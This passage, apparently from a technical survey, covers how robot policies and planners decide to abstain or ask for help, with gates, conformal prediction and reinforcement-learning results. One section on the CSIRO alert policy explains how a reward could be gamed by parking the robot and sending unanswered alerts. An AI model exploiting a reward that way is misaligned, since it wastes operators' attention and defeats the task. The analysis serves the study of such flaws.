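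They next tried a gate, a check that runs before the arm moves. It runs the policy twice on the same camera image, once with the instruction and once with an empty one, and compares the two planned bursts of movement. If they are nearly the same, the instruction has made little difference, and the gate holds the arm still for the whole run.

Jang and colleagues decided what counts as nearly the same by running each policy repeatedly on identical inputs and measuring how much its movements varied by chance. They set the gate's threshold at the 95th percentile of those differences. For their own version of GR00T N1.7, the threshold was 1.18. The typical difference was 0.23 for "do something" and 2.67 for a real instruction, so the gate could easily separate them.

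The table compares the policies' success on real instructions with and without these two remedies. The first column shows how often each policy completed a task with an empty instruction and no remedy.

| Policy | Unrequested task completed | Success, no remedy | Success with the sentence | Success with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 94.0% | 96.0% | 96.0% | 73.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 (Jang and colleagues' version) | 63.0% | 92.5% | 88.0% | 91.5% |
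| Evo-1 | 56.5% | 92.0% | 80.0% | 87.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 (Nvidia's version) | 43.5% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Fast-WAM | 30.5% | 95.5% | 82.0% | 95.5% |
| SmolVLA | 2.5% | 75.5% | 1.0% | 67.5% |

For five of the six policies, the gate held the arm still in at least 96% of runs with each kind of taskless input, and it wrongly blocked at most 5% of real instructions. It did worse on both measures with π0.5, letting through 10.5% of the "do something" runs and 34.0% of the "xxx" runs, and blocking 22.0% of real instructions.

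Most of the blocked instructions were for three tasks, including the one π0.5 usually performs when given no instruction. This makes sense if the gate detects only whether the instruction changes the first movement. A policy that puts the bowl on the plate by default will start much the same way when asked to put it there.

The gate's value depends on how often a robot receives nonsense. Suppose 1% of the inputs to π0.5 are like "xxx" and the rest are real instructions. In 1,000 inputs, the gate would prevent five to seven unrequested tasks and lose about 220 requested ones. It would be worth having only if an unrequested task were more than 30 times as bad as a lost requested one. With Jang and colleagues' version of GR00T N1.7, the gate would prevent about six unrequested tasks and lose about ten requested ones, which is much easier to accept.

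The gate has other limits. It works only at the start of a run, because the movements for different instructions become too similar once the arm is moving. Jang and colleagues did not test it on impossible instructions. "Eat the cream cheese" probably sends the arm towards the cheese, in which case the gate would let the instruction through.

The last remedy was to add the missing examples of when to hold still. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned GR00T N1.7 on 200 demonstrations. In about 15% of the training samples, they replaced the instruction with an empty string, a neutral sentence or random letters, and made holding still the correct action. They trained three versions with different random seeds and compared them with one trained the same way without the replacements.

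None of the three versions completed a task in 1,800 runs where the instruction was blank, "do something" or "xxx", while the comparison version completed one in 60.5% to 63.0% of its runs. The three also followed real instructions about as well as before. Training differed only in the replaced samples, so this is good evidence that missing examples are at least part of the problem.

But the arm didn't always stay still. Small movements added up over a run, and the results varied widely among the three versions. One version held still in at least 87.5% of runs with every kind of input that contained no task, while another held still in only 1.0% of runs with one kind of such input.

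The fine-tuning also did not help with instructions that name an absent object, such as "open the refrigerator door" in a kitchen without a refrigerator. All three versions moved in every run, and they completed some other task in 66% to 70% of runs, compared with 63.5% for the comparison version. Like the fine-tuned model in AbstainEQA, they had learned what an input with no task looks like, but did not check whether the robot could do what the instruction said. A later section covers a different approach, training that penalizes each request for help.

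### Planners as gatekeepers

If a VLA policy can't detect when an instruction is impossible, the planner directing it must do so. Google DeepMind introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark for planners in this role, on 30 July 2026 together with Gemini Robotics ER 2, the successor to the planner in RoboAbstention. Developers can connect a VLA policy to ER 2 as a tool, which ER 2 calls to move the robot.

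According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, ASIMOV-Agentic tests four abilities of a robot's planner. The planner should refuse tasks that break the robot's operating limits, and trigger a protective stop if hardware fails or a person comes too close. It should keep the VLA policy from attempting tasks that are infeasible or too unlike its training. It should also ask a person for help when an instruction or a scene is unclear. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), which surveys robot benchmarks, describes some of the test cases as decisions about payload and reach.

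Google's launch posts give no scores for ASIMOV-Agentic, and the model card (Google DeepMind, 2026) refers readers to a separate safety report. Parada (2026) writes in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that the benchmark measures whether the planner can predict that a task is possible and call for a person when it is uncertain. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that ER 2 beat ER 1.6 on two other tests, one of following safety instructions and one of noticing people nearby. ER 2 also stopped a humanoid robot when a person was close and resumed only after the area was clear. These results are useful evidence about protective stops, but we can infer little from them about whether ER 2 would ask which red bowl the user wants.

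The planner's decision matters even more because later stages are unlikely to catch a mistake. If the planner guesses that the user meant the left bowl, it tells the policy to pick up the left bowl. That instruction is clear and possible, so even a VLA policy that could recognise ambiguity would have no reason to stop.

### What still images and simulations leave out

A model in RoboAbstention sees one picture and gives one reply. It can't turn its camera, open a cupboard or hear the answer to a question. Yeke and colleagues acknowledge that their test leaves out dialogue and changes in the scene. These omissions could make planners look worse than they are, since a robot that starts on a doubtful plan may discover its mistake before it touches anything. They could also make planners look better than they are, since a planner that asks a sensible question may misunderstand the reply.

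Still images also can't show whether a robot stops in time. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 was off by 0.96 seconds on average in a video test of finding the moment when something happens, such as when to stop pouring coffee. A delay that long could spill a drink, or injure someone if the robot was supposed to stop for their hand. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* notes that timing tests still lack start-to-finish measurements on real robots.

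Because the kitchen was simulated, Jang and colleagues could repeat a scene exactly and change only the instruction, which would be difficult with real bowls. Some randomness still remained, since with an empty instruction, two runs from the same starting state but with different seeds had the same outcome in only 47% to 65% of cases. The percentages therefore describe how a policy tends to behave and can't be used to predict what it will do in a particular run.

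Their results come from a single kitchen layout with no people and no hazardous tasks, and the tests of impossible actions and swapped instructions used only the two versions of GR00T N1.7. Holding still also carried no penalty. An arm that waited until the end of the run got full marks, but a drone that did the same would drain its battery.

None of these tests measures how often a working robot receives an empty, garbled or impossible instruction, although the case for a gate like Jang and colleagues' depends on that frequency. Measuring it would require trials of real robots with real users over many days. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* reports that no benchmark yet uses such trials to score whether robots do what their users intended. It recommends that such a benchmark also count how many questions the robot asks and how often a person has to step in.

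## How can a robot tell that it should not act?

To abstain at the right moments, a robot needs a measure of doubt and a cut-off above which it does not act. A language model's own confidence is a poor measure because these models are often confident when wrong. Conformal prediction sets the cut-off using past cases with known answers, which puts a proven bound on the error rate even if the model's confidence is unreliable. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) credits Vovk and collaborators with developing the theory over several decades.

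### Setting the cut-off from past cases

Suppose the delivery drone's software has three options at each house: the left patio, the right patio and neither. It gives each option a confidence score, and the three scores add up to 1. The operator wants the drone to rule out unlikely options without discarding the right one in more than 20% of deliveries.

The operator first collects held-out examples, which are past deliveries that the software did not train on and for which the operator knows the right answer. Suppose there are nine, and the software gave the right option confidences of 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.80, 0.74, 0.66, 0.52, 0.35 and 0.12. Each example's score is 1 minus that confidence, so the scores run from 0.05 to 0.88. A high score means that the software gave the right option low confidence.

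The cut-off is a quantile of these scores. With N examples and a tolerated failure rate of ε, the operator sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Here the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth score is 0.65. At each new house, the drone keeps every option with a score of at most 0.65, which means a confidence of at least 0.35. It delivers only if exactly one option remains and that option is a patio.

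| New delivery | Left patio | Right patio | Neither | Options kept | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear instruction | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.07 | Left | Deliver |
| Two similar patios | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.10 | Left, right | Ask which one |
| Builders on both patios | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.80 | Neither | Call a person |

The bound comes from ranking the scores. If the new delivery comes from the same source as the nine examples, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the ten. It ranks among the lowest eight 80% of the time, and in those cases the drone keeps the right option. The bound holds even if the confidences are inaccurate. If the software got worse, it would give the right options less confidence, the cut-off would fall, and the drone would keep more options and ask more questions.

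The 80% applies to all deliveries, including those where the drone asks. In 100 deliveries, the drone may exclude the right option in 20. If it acts on only 50, and all 20 failures are among them, 40% of its own choices are wrong. This difference between the error rate across all cases and the error rate when the robot acts matters for motor policies.

### KnowNo and the price of its questions

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) was the first paper to use conformal prediction with a language-model planner. In its main example, someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter and one is metal. The paper's system, KnowNo, has the language model write four possible next steps and adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then chooses among the five lettered options, and KnowNo uses the probability of each letter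 as the model's confidence in that option. The probability of a whole written plan would be less useful, because it depends heavily on the plan's length.

If only one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it shows the remaining options to a person, who picks the right one or stops the robot if the right one is missing.

For a task with several steps, the rank argument fails if each step counts as a separate example, because what the robot sees at one step depends on what it did earlier. Ren and colleagues therefore treat a whole task as one example and give it the score of its worst step. The bound then applies to getting every step right.

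The researchers calibrated KnowNo on 400 examples, which took about an hour and a half to label for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones. They aimed above their target in case the examples were unrepresentative. By their formula, being 99% sure of reaching 85% with 400 examples requires calibrating for about 89%.

The table gives the results of two tests on real robots. The "no help" robot always carried out the likeliest option.

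| Test | Target | Right plan, no help | Right plan, KnowNo | Task completed, KnowNo | Help requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food on a table | 75% | 41% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Tidying a kitchen counter | 85% | 62% | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |

KnowNo reached both targets for plans, but in the kitchen it completed only 76% of tasks. The proof assumes that the arm can carry out whatever the planner chooses, but sometimes the arm couldn't.

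The robots also asked for help very often, at least once in 92% of the sorting trials. This is partly because Ren and colleagues deliberately made the instructions ambiguous. Still, KnowNo asked less often than a simpler method that adds options until their total confidence reaches a set level. That method asked for help in 81% of kitchen tasks to get the same share of plans right as KnowNo.

In 100 kitchen tasks, KnowNo asked 67 questions and got 25 more plans right than the robot did without help, or one more for every 2.7 questions. Asking is therefore worthwhile if a wrong plan is more than 2.7 times as bad as a question. Pathak and Krishna penalize a wrong repair about 3.3 times as heavily as a question, and at that ratio KnowNo's questions would only just be worthwhile.

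With a weaker model, the robot has to ask for help more often to reach the same target. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, tended to favour the last two answer letters, whatever they stood for. With GPT-3.5 as its planner, KnowNo still got 87% of kitchen plans right, but it asked for help in 86% of tasks.

### Teams of robots

*Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) extended the method to robot teams. A single planner for the whole team would have to compare every combination of actions. With 28 possible actions per robot, that is 784 combinations for two robots and about 5 × 10²¹ for fifteen. In the paper's system, S-ATLAS, the robots choose in turn, and each takes account of the choices already made. Two robots then need to score only 56 options in total.

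Each robot keeps its own set of plausible actions, so a person can see which robot needs help. Before asking for help, a robot with more than one action left can ask the team to choose again in a different order. Wang, He and Kantaros tried this in five cases and it resolved two. In one of those two, the first robot could not decide between going to a water bottle and going to the closed fridge that contained it. When another robot chose first, the only option left was the fridge.

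In simulated household missions planned with GPT-3.5, 94.6% of plans were correct with a target of 90%, and 96.6% with a target of 95%. The robots needed a person's help with 4.4% and 8.1% of decisions, respectively. These help rates are much lower than KnowNo's, but the instructions were also clearer, such as "Deliver the potato to the sink". At the 90% target, a robot would still ask for help about once on average in a mission with 24 decisions.

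The help rate depended heavily on the language model. At the same 90% target, it was 25% with Llama 2-7b, a small model from 2023, and 8.9% with its successor, Llama 3-8b. Current planners would probably ask less often than these models did, although RoboAbstention suggests that ambiguity remains hard for them.

### Separating an unclear instruction from a missing skill

KnowNo cannot detect that the arm lacks a skill, since it judges only written plans. Yuan and colleagues, whose robot judges the predicted outcomes of its own movements, use conformal prediction to decide which outcomes remain plausible. One of their examples involves a block and a table with several holes. The candidate movements put the block in the back left hole, put it in the back right hole, or fail. Yuan and colleagues give these confidences for three instructions:

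| Instruction | Back left | Back right | Failed insertion | None of the above | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the hole in the back left corner" | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Act |
| "my dominant-hand side hole" | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.15 | Ask which side |
| "the front left hole" | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.87 | Ask for a correction |

The drone's cut-off of 0.35 would produce the same three responses. If "none of the above" and another option both remain, the robot asks a question, because it may have misunderstood the instruction.

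When several options are acceptable, KnowNo needs to keep only one of them. Yuan and colleagues calibrate their robot to keep them all, so that it asks which one the user prefers instead of guessing. Asking makes sense when the choice depends on whether the user is left- or right-handed, but less sense when it is between two similar red bowls.

They also had to make the vision-language model less overconfident before calibrating it. When every candidate movement went to the right-hand hole, the model tended to approve that choice and overlook that the user might be left-handed. So they have the model list what the user might mean, estimate the probability of each meaning, and rate the options separately under each one. The confidence in option y is the sum, over meanings θ, of P(y | θ) × P(θ). Suppose the two meanings are equally likely and no candidate goes left. Under the left-handed meaning,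 most of the confidence goes to "none of the above", which ends up with nearly half of the total, so the robot no longer acts at once.

Yuan and colleagues tested this with a target of 85% on a real robot arm that put a cup in one of two bins. The table shows the results of 20 trials with ambiguous instructions. For the last version, they also trained the arm on people's corrections.

| Version | Succeeded | Rightly held back | Acted and failed | Needlessly held back |
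|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without calibration | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| With calibration and questions | 13 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| After training on corrections | 16 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Calibration and questions cut the missed abstentions from eight to two. The later training raised the number of successes, but the arm stopped abstaining and failed twice as often. If each abstention carries a penalty A and each failure a penalty E, the total penalty was 5A + 2E before the training and 4E after it. The training was therefore an improvement only if A was more than 40% of E. A higher success rate alone doesn't show that the training was an improvement, though with 20 trials, a couple of lucky runs could change the 40% figure a lot.

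The system also needed less physical help than two alternatives. In the block task, people controlled the arm for 5% of the time, compared with 6% when they decided when to step in. The figure was 26% when the arm asked for help each time several copies of its policy disagreed. Yuan and colleagues count a spoken question as a single control step, which favours their system. But the figure for disagreement may also be high because copies of a policy can disagree about how to grasp a cup even if every grasp would work.

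### Why disagreement can mislead

Disagreement among candidate movements is nevertheless a popular measure of doubt for VLA policies. Many systems draw several candidates, score them and carry out the best. If the candidates differ a lot, the policy might be unsure. This check is meant to catch movements that are likely to go wrong, whereas Jang and colleagues' gate checks whether an instruction changes the movement.

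Singh, Happi and colleagues (2026), in *BOKBO*, tested it on a simulated arm that picks up groceries. The software made eight candidate movements by adding random noise, at one of five strengths, to the policy's movement. A movement counted as unsafe if it broke a safety limit, nearly always by pressing too hard. A limit of 50 newtons for every object would have classed 45% of movements as unsafe. Even expert demonstrations exceeded that limit in 92% of runs with the butter, so Singh and colleagues set a separate limit for each object based on the experts' force, which reduced the unsafe share to 8.6%.

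Disagreement among the candidates had a correlation of 0.98 with the strength of the noise and −0.007 with unsafe movements. This is expected, because all eight candidates are the same movement plus noise, so the spread among them shows how much noise the software added. The policy's confidence in the chosen movement had the same problem.

Disagreement is a weak signal of unsafe movements when it comes from the policy itself, though it is useless when it comes from added noise. Singh and colleagues also drew candidates using the policy's own randomness, without adding noise to the movement. Disagreement's correlation with the sampling setting then fell to about 0.40, and its correlation with unsafe movements grew to about 0.20 in magnitude.

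Singh and colleagues did better with a small network trained to predict unsafe movements, which reached an absolute correlation of 0.38. Its inputs include the camera images, the arm's position, the proposed movement and the task. Their system, BOKBO, abstains when the predicted danger is above a cut-off chosen on held-out data. The ranges in the table show the 5th to 95th percentiles across repeated reshuffles of the data.

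| Method | Share of executed movements that were unsafe | Range | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always act | 8.6% | – | 100% |
| Predictor with an ordinary held-out cut-off | 3.4% | 2.0–14.3% | 79% |
| BOKBO | 3.1% | 1.8–6.1% | 80% |
| Perfect predictor | 0% | – | 91% |

The predictor accounts for most of the improvement. The conformal step barely changes the typical result, but it makes a bad result much less likely. Task success rose from 68% to 71%, but the 71% is presumably a share of the movements the arm carried out, since an arm that declines to act doesn't finish its task. If so, only about 57% of all decisions led to success, and an operator who mainly wants groceries moved might prefer the arm that always acts.

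### What BOKBO's rule guarantees

Singh and colleagues present a theorem that at most a chosen share of executed movements, such as 5%, will be unsafe. Their calibration rule limits something else, the share of all decisions that are both executed and unsafe. (As printed, the formula picks the lowest cut-off that meets the limit, at which the arm would never move. They presumably meant the highest.) The two shares are related by

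P(unsafe given executed) = P(executed and unsafe) / P(executed).

If the rule limits unsafe executed movements to 5% of all decisions, up to 6.25% of executed movements can be unsafe when the arm executes 80% of its decisions, and up to 25% when it executes only 20%.

The theorem cannot be right as stated, because it fails for a predictor that assigns danger scores at random. Suppose such a predictor scores 1,000 movements, 86 of which are unsafe. The arm can execute 581 of the 1,000, and about 50 of those will be unsafe. This meets the rule, because 50 is 5% of all decisions. But 8.6% of the executed movements are unsafe, the same rate as with no abstention at all. The theorem is supposed to hold for any score, but when Singh and colleagues used disagreement as the danger score in their experiments, the executed movements met the 5% limit in only 12% of the reshuffles.

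The proof relies on conformal risk control, which extends conformal prediction to other kinds of loss. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) both state its key condition, that the loss in each case must never rise as the system becomes more cautious. The share of all decisions that are both executed and unsafe meets this condition, because a stricter cut-off can only remove movements from that group.

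The share of executed movements that are unsafe can fall when the cut-off is loosened. Suppose a strict cut-off allows one movement, which is unsafe, and a looser one also allows nine safe movements. Loosening the cut-off then reduces the unsafe share from 100% to 10%. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that if the loss can fall as the cut-off is loosened, the real loss can exceed the target by an arbitrary amount.

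The mistake has little effect in BOKBO's main results. The unsafe movements it executed were 3.1% of executed movements and about 2.5% of all decisions, both well under 5%. An operator who wants at most 5% of executed movements to be unsafe, and expects to execute 80%, could set the rule's limit at 4% (80% of 5%). This approximation is unproven, so the operator should check it on fresh data. The mistake would matter much more for a cautious robot that rarely acts, because unsafe movements could be a small share of its decisions but a large share of its actions.

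### Checking whether a task is familiar

Singh and colleagues' predictor evaluates each proposed movement. *Act, Think or Abstain* (Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci, 2026) describes a method that checks the task before the robot moves, by comparing the first camera image and the instruction with those from earlier successful runs.

The policy already turns images and words into lists of numbers. Izzo and colleagues join the two lists, compress them to 64 numbers, and describe the successful runs as three clusters in that space, each with its own centre and spread. This description is called a Gaussian mixture. For a new task z, they calculate the distance to the nearest cluster,

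D(z) = min over k of √((z − μₖ)ᵀ Σₖ⁻¹ (z − μₖ)),

where μₖ is the centre of cluster k and Σₖ describes its spread. Dividing by the spread means that a difference counts for less in a direction where successful runs already vary a lot.

A small network turns the distance into one of three decisions. The robot acts if the task is familiar and abstains if it is very unfamiliar. In between, it "thinks": its vision-language model describes the scene and suggests subgoals. The software adds this text to the instruction and recalculates the distance. The robot acts if the task now looks familiar and otherwise abstains. In three example runs, the distances were 29.3 for a task the robot carried out, 37.0 for one it thought about and 41.1 for one it declined.

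Izzo and colleagues measured the three-way choice with the F1 score, which combines how many of a decision's cases the network finds with how often it is right when it picks that decision. Averaged over the three decisions, F1 was 85.8% with the SmolVLA policy and 87.5% with π0. With SmolVLA, images alone reached 84.3% and instructions alone 54.8%, so most of the information came from the camera. These scores need some care because the examples of tasks to think about were artificial. A real run either succeeds or fails, so Izzo and colleagues made these examples by blending the numbers from successful and failed runs.

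Their simulated runs are a better test. They ran the two policies 1,440 times in total, on ordinary tasks and on versions altered by, for example, moving objects or changing goals. Their counts imply a coverage of 53% and a selective risk of about 7%. Without the check, the policies failed in 56% of runs. Of the 682 abstentions, 641 prevented a failure and 41 were needless.

Telling when not to act would be harder in a home than on the altered tasks, since the policies almost always failed on some of those tasks. But the check caused only 7 needless abstentions on the 240 ordinary runs, so a robot that mostly receives familiar tasks would lose little by using it.

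Abstaining also saved time, because the robot no longer spent minutes on attempts that were going to fail. In 90 runs on a real arm, the average time fell from 171 to 71 seconds. The arm abstained 40 times, and 34 of those abstentions prevented a failure. On a workstation graphics card, the check delayed the first movement by about half a second, or 1.6 seconds with thinking. Many robots could not carry such a card.

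The check happens once, before the robot starts, so it cannot help if a person reaches into the scene halfway through. In *LM-X*, Lou, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to estimate throughout a task how far its movements are likely to be from the right ones. A warning goes off when this estimate rises sharply. When set to give a false alarm in 10% of successful runs, the warning came an average of 1.54 seconds before a failure on seven real-robot tasks.

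That is enough time to stop an arm but hardly enough to ask a person anything. If each false alarm stopped the robot, it would also interrupt about ten of every 100 tasks it would otherwise complete. Lou and colleagues only recorded the warnings and did not use them to control the robot. They add that the estimate doesn't guarantee that an unfamiliar situation is safe.

### Where the guarantees stop

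A conformal guarantee is an average over cases. Suppose 90% of deliveries take place in clear weather and 10% in fog. If the drone keeps the right option in 95% of the clear deliveries and 45% of the foggy ones, it meets a 90% target overall, even though it loses the right option in more than half of the foggy ones. *A Gentle Introduction* notes that no method can guarantee the target for every individual input without assumptions about the data.

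An operator can calibrate a separate cut-off for each group that matters. Singh and colleagues did this for each grocery item because a single cut-off for all items gave too little protection with ketchup. On the worst item, the share of reshuffles that met the 5% limit rose from 71% to 93%, while coverage fell from 80% to 74%. Each group needs at least 19 examples of its own for a 5% limit, and the operator has to identify the groups in advance.

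The basic guarantee also holds only on average across the sets of examples that the operator might have collected, so the true rate for any one set can be above or below the target. Yuan and colleagues used 80 examples. With an 85% target and no safety margin, the formula in Ren and colleagues' paper implies that a set of 80 will usually give a true rate between about 78% and 91%. With 400 examples, the range narrows to about 82% to 88%.

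These methods assume that deployment resembles calibration. Singh and colleagues tested that assumption by adding more noise to the movements than was used to calibrate BOKBO. The unsafe share of executed movements rose to 8.7%, yet the arm abstained less often, with coverage rising from 78% to 84%. Wang, He and Kantaros mention versions of conformal prediction that tolerate limited changes, but an operator would still have to guess how large the change will be.

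KnowNo's guarantee also assumes that the people who answer the robot's questions always choose correctly. If they get 5% of answers wrong and the robot asks about 67% of tasks, its success rate could fall by about 3 percentage points.

Conformal prediction also doesn't account for the penalty for abstaining. Ren and colleagues try to minimize the average number of options, but choosing from two interrupts a person about as much as choosing from four. The cut-off can conflict with Chow's rule. With the cut-off of 0.35, the drone would deliver if its confidences were 0.60, 0.34 and 0.06. If those confidences are well calibrated, it has a 40% chance of being wrong. Under Chow's rule, with a penalty of 10 for asking and 100 for an error, it should ask whenever that chance is above 10%.

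A stricter target can cause the opposite mistake. If the cut-off fell to 0.05, the drone would ask about a delivery with confidences of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, even though it should deliver if the penalty for asking is 30.

Adding a penalty for abstaining to the loss in conformal risk control would not solve this, because the penalty would rise with caution and the proof requires a loss that does not. An operator can still try several targets on held-out cases, count the errors and questions, and choose the target with the lowest total penalty. But the drone would then use the same cut-off whether it had one minute of battery left or ten.

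## How is a robot trained to decline when declining has a price?

A cut-off from conformal prediction doesn't account for the downside of asking for help. Reinforcement learning can, because the designer chooses the reward. The software tries actions, receives a number after each one, and gradually learns to favour actions that lead to the highest total. The simplest reward for teaching a robot to ask for help is 1 if it completes its task and 0 if it fails, minus r for each request.

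Let r be the penalty for asking a question divided by the loss from a failed delivery. Suppose a drone picks the right patio 50% of the time on its own and 90% of the time after asking. Asking is worthwhile if r is below 0.4, the increase in the drone's chance of success. This is the earlier asking threshold in different units. If r is 0.01, the drone will ask whenever an answer adds more than one percentage point to its chance of success, and the operator will have to answer many questions. If r is 0.5, the drone will never ask about the patios and will get half of them wrong.

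### Finding a price that fits a budget

An operator who can allow one question per delivery can't easily tell which r will make the robot ask that often, and training a new robot for every candidate r would be slow. Min, Wu and colleagues (2025) found a shortcut, described in *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions*, and tested it on a small language model doing household tasks in a text-only simulation. The hints about an object's location were ambiguous, and people sometimes moved things. At any step, the model could call on a better-trained version of itself.

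Min and colleagues first recorded runs in which help arrived at random moments. From these they modeled which situations tend to follow which, with and without help, and trained a second model to estimate the chance of success from each situation. A standard calculation could then find the best policy for any r and predict how many requests for help that policy would make. This took minutes and needed no new runs, so they could adjust r until the prediction matched the budget. Finally, they trained a language model to imitate the resulting policy.

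Under this reward, the robot should ask when

S(help) − S(alone) > r × (M(help) − M(alone)),

where S is the chance of success and M is the expected number of requests from that point on. M matters because help now can make later requests more or less likely.

The paper's printed formula instead multiplies each M by the chance of success. If no later requests follow, a robot using that formula would prioritize a request that raises its chance of success from 10% to 30% over one that raises it from 50% to 90%. The second request prevents twice as many failures, and nothing in the reward justifies ranking it lower.

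The method still worked well on the harder of two sets of tasks:

| Policy | Success | Requests per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 30.0% | 0 |
| Ask when success looks unlikely | 42.5% | 1.0 |
| Ask at random | 47.5% | 1.1 |
| Learned, high r | 47.5% | 0.4 |
| Learned, middle r | 62.5% | 1.0 |
| Learned, low r | 60.0% | 2.2 |
| Always ask | 67.5% | 7.8 |

The test had only 40 tasks, so the gap between the middle and low r is a single task. The middle r's lead of six tasks over random asking is more convincing.

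Asking for help whenever the estimated chance of success fell below a cut-off worked worse than asking at random. One step of help would raise the estimate above the cut-off, then the small model would take over and get stuck again, and this happened repeatedly. The same estimate worked well for deciding whether to abandon a task, because there is no switching back and forth after that decision.

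The budget was less reliable when the price of help was low. From the highest price to the lowest, the calculation predicted 0.4, 0.8 and 1.1 requests per task, but the trained models made 0.4, 1.0 and 2.2. An operator who had planned for 1.1 requests per task would need twice as many staff.

Making the recordings also took a lot of help. Min and colleagues ran each of 1,000 training tasks three times at each of seven rates of help, from never to always. At about ten steps per run, that comes to roughly 100,000 calls for help, which another model can supply but a person can't.

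### Learning when a person can help

In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) used human helpers and far fewer recordings. Their alert policy, developed at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, is for a robot that explores places such as tunnels and sometimes gets stuck. When it does, a remote operator can set a waypoint, a spot on the map for the robot to head towards. At each step, the policy determines whether the robot carries on or alerts the operator.

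Jiang and colleagues used offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recordings, without sending live operators thousands of bad alerts. They started with 134 simulated runs from *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), which compared how novices and experts supervise a robot. They added simulated waypoints modelled on 27 of its participants and cut the runs into more than 99,000 short sequences. Offline training can overrate actions that the recordings rarely include, so they used conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of such actions.

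The network also learned to estimate how much progress the robot will make on its own and how much a person's help will achieve. The first estimate is based on periods when the robot wasn't following a person's waypoint, and the second on how much new area it explored after past interventions. Neither estimate triggers an alert directly, but learning to make them helps the network detect what affects the value of asking for help.

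The table shows the reward for each step, assuming that the terms for alerts replace the ordinary reward for progress.

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| No alert, explored area grows | +1 |
| No alert, explored area doesn't grow | −1 |
| Operator responds, explored area grows | +6 to +11 |
| Operator responds, explored area doesn't grow | −1 |
| Nobody responds, robot makes progress anyway | −1 |
| Nobody responds, robot stays stuck | +1 |

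The third row comes from the formula 1 + 10/(1 + e^(−Δ)), where Δ is the newly explored area.

A stuck robot therefore earns 1 for an alert that nobody answers and loses 1 for staying silent. If it is stuck for 60 steps while the operator is away, it loses 60 by waiting quietly and gains 60 by sending an alert at every step, as much as it would earn by exploring the whole time. If the alert terms are added to the ordinary reward instead, the totals are −60 for waiting and 0 for alerting, so constant alerts still score higher, and no penalty discourages them.

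The alert policy can't exploit this by deliberately getting the robot stuck, because other software steers it. But if a single policy controlled both the wheels and the alerts, it could earn the same reward by parking the robot in a corner and sending alerts that went unanswered.

An unneeded alert can also earn the robot more reward than carrying on when the operator does respond. When the robot is making good progress, carrying on earns 1 point, while an alert earns at least 6 if the operator responds and −1 otherwise. The alert earns more on average if the operator responds more than 2 times in 7. A safer reward would subtract points for every alert and add points only for the progress that the person added. Jiang and colleagues measured this added progress by replaying 40 situations with and without help, and found that help added an average of 7.7 square metres of explored area.

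The researchers compared their policy with three others. The threshold policy sends an alert if the robot moves less than 4 cm in 12 seconds or explores nothing new in 10 seconds. The score policy sends one if the robot's expected progress is below 0.2 without help and above 0.2 with help, on scales from 0 to 1. LinUCB learns which choice earns more reward in each situation, but ignores what happens later. The table gives the results of 100 simulated runs, half with simulated experts and half with simulated novices.

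| Policy | Area explored with experts (m²) | Area explored with novices (m²) | Area per alert with experts (m²) | Area per alert with novices (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 199.0 | 189.7 | 8.3 | 4.7 |
| Score | 218.6 | 205.4 | 14.6 | 10.8 |
| LinUCB | 224.3 | 205.8 | 16.8 | 13.2 |
| Reinforcement learning without the two estimates | 220.2 | 198.6 | 17.4 | 14.8 |
| Full policy | 232.0 | 217.0 | 21.1 | 16.7 |

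The full policy did best, but the simple score policy achieved more than half of the full policy's gain in explored area over the threshold policy. Reinforcement learning without the two estimates explored less area than LinUCB. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from estimating what the robot and the person can each achieve, and a team without the means for reinforcement learning could start with those estimates.

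Jiang and colleagues also had 20 people, mostly novices, supervise a real four-legged robot outdoors. Each person did three ten-minute sessions while also checking the robot's labels for objects it spotted.

| Measure | No alerts | Threshold | Full policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Reported workload (0–100) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

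The full policy sent fewer alerts than the threshold policy, so it didn't exploit the reward by sending people too many. Conservative Q-learning may have helped prevent that exploitation. A policy that kept learning from live operators would have more chances to learn that unneeded alerts increase its reward.

Workload was lowest with the full policy and highest with no alerts, because without alerts people had to keep watching the robot. So a help request can save attention even though it also takes some. Participants didn't trust the full policy significantly more than the threshold policy, or find its alerts more useful. The study didn't test the score policy or LinUCB, so it can't show whether real operators would notice reinforcement learning's advantage over simpler methods.

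### Paying for useful questions

Like an alert, a question has to be well timed, but it also has to be about the right thing. *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues, 2025) trained an agent for a task called Ask-to-Act. In a simulated home, a user says "Bring the cup and place it on the coffee table" when there are several cups. The agent has to look around, work out how the cups differ, and ask yes-or-no questions about colour, location or size until it knows which one the user wants.

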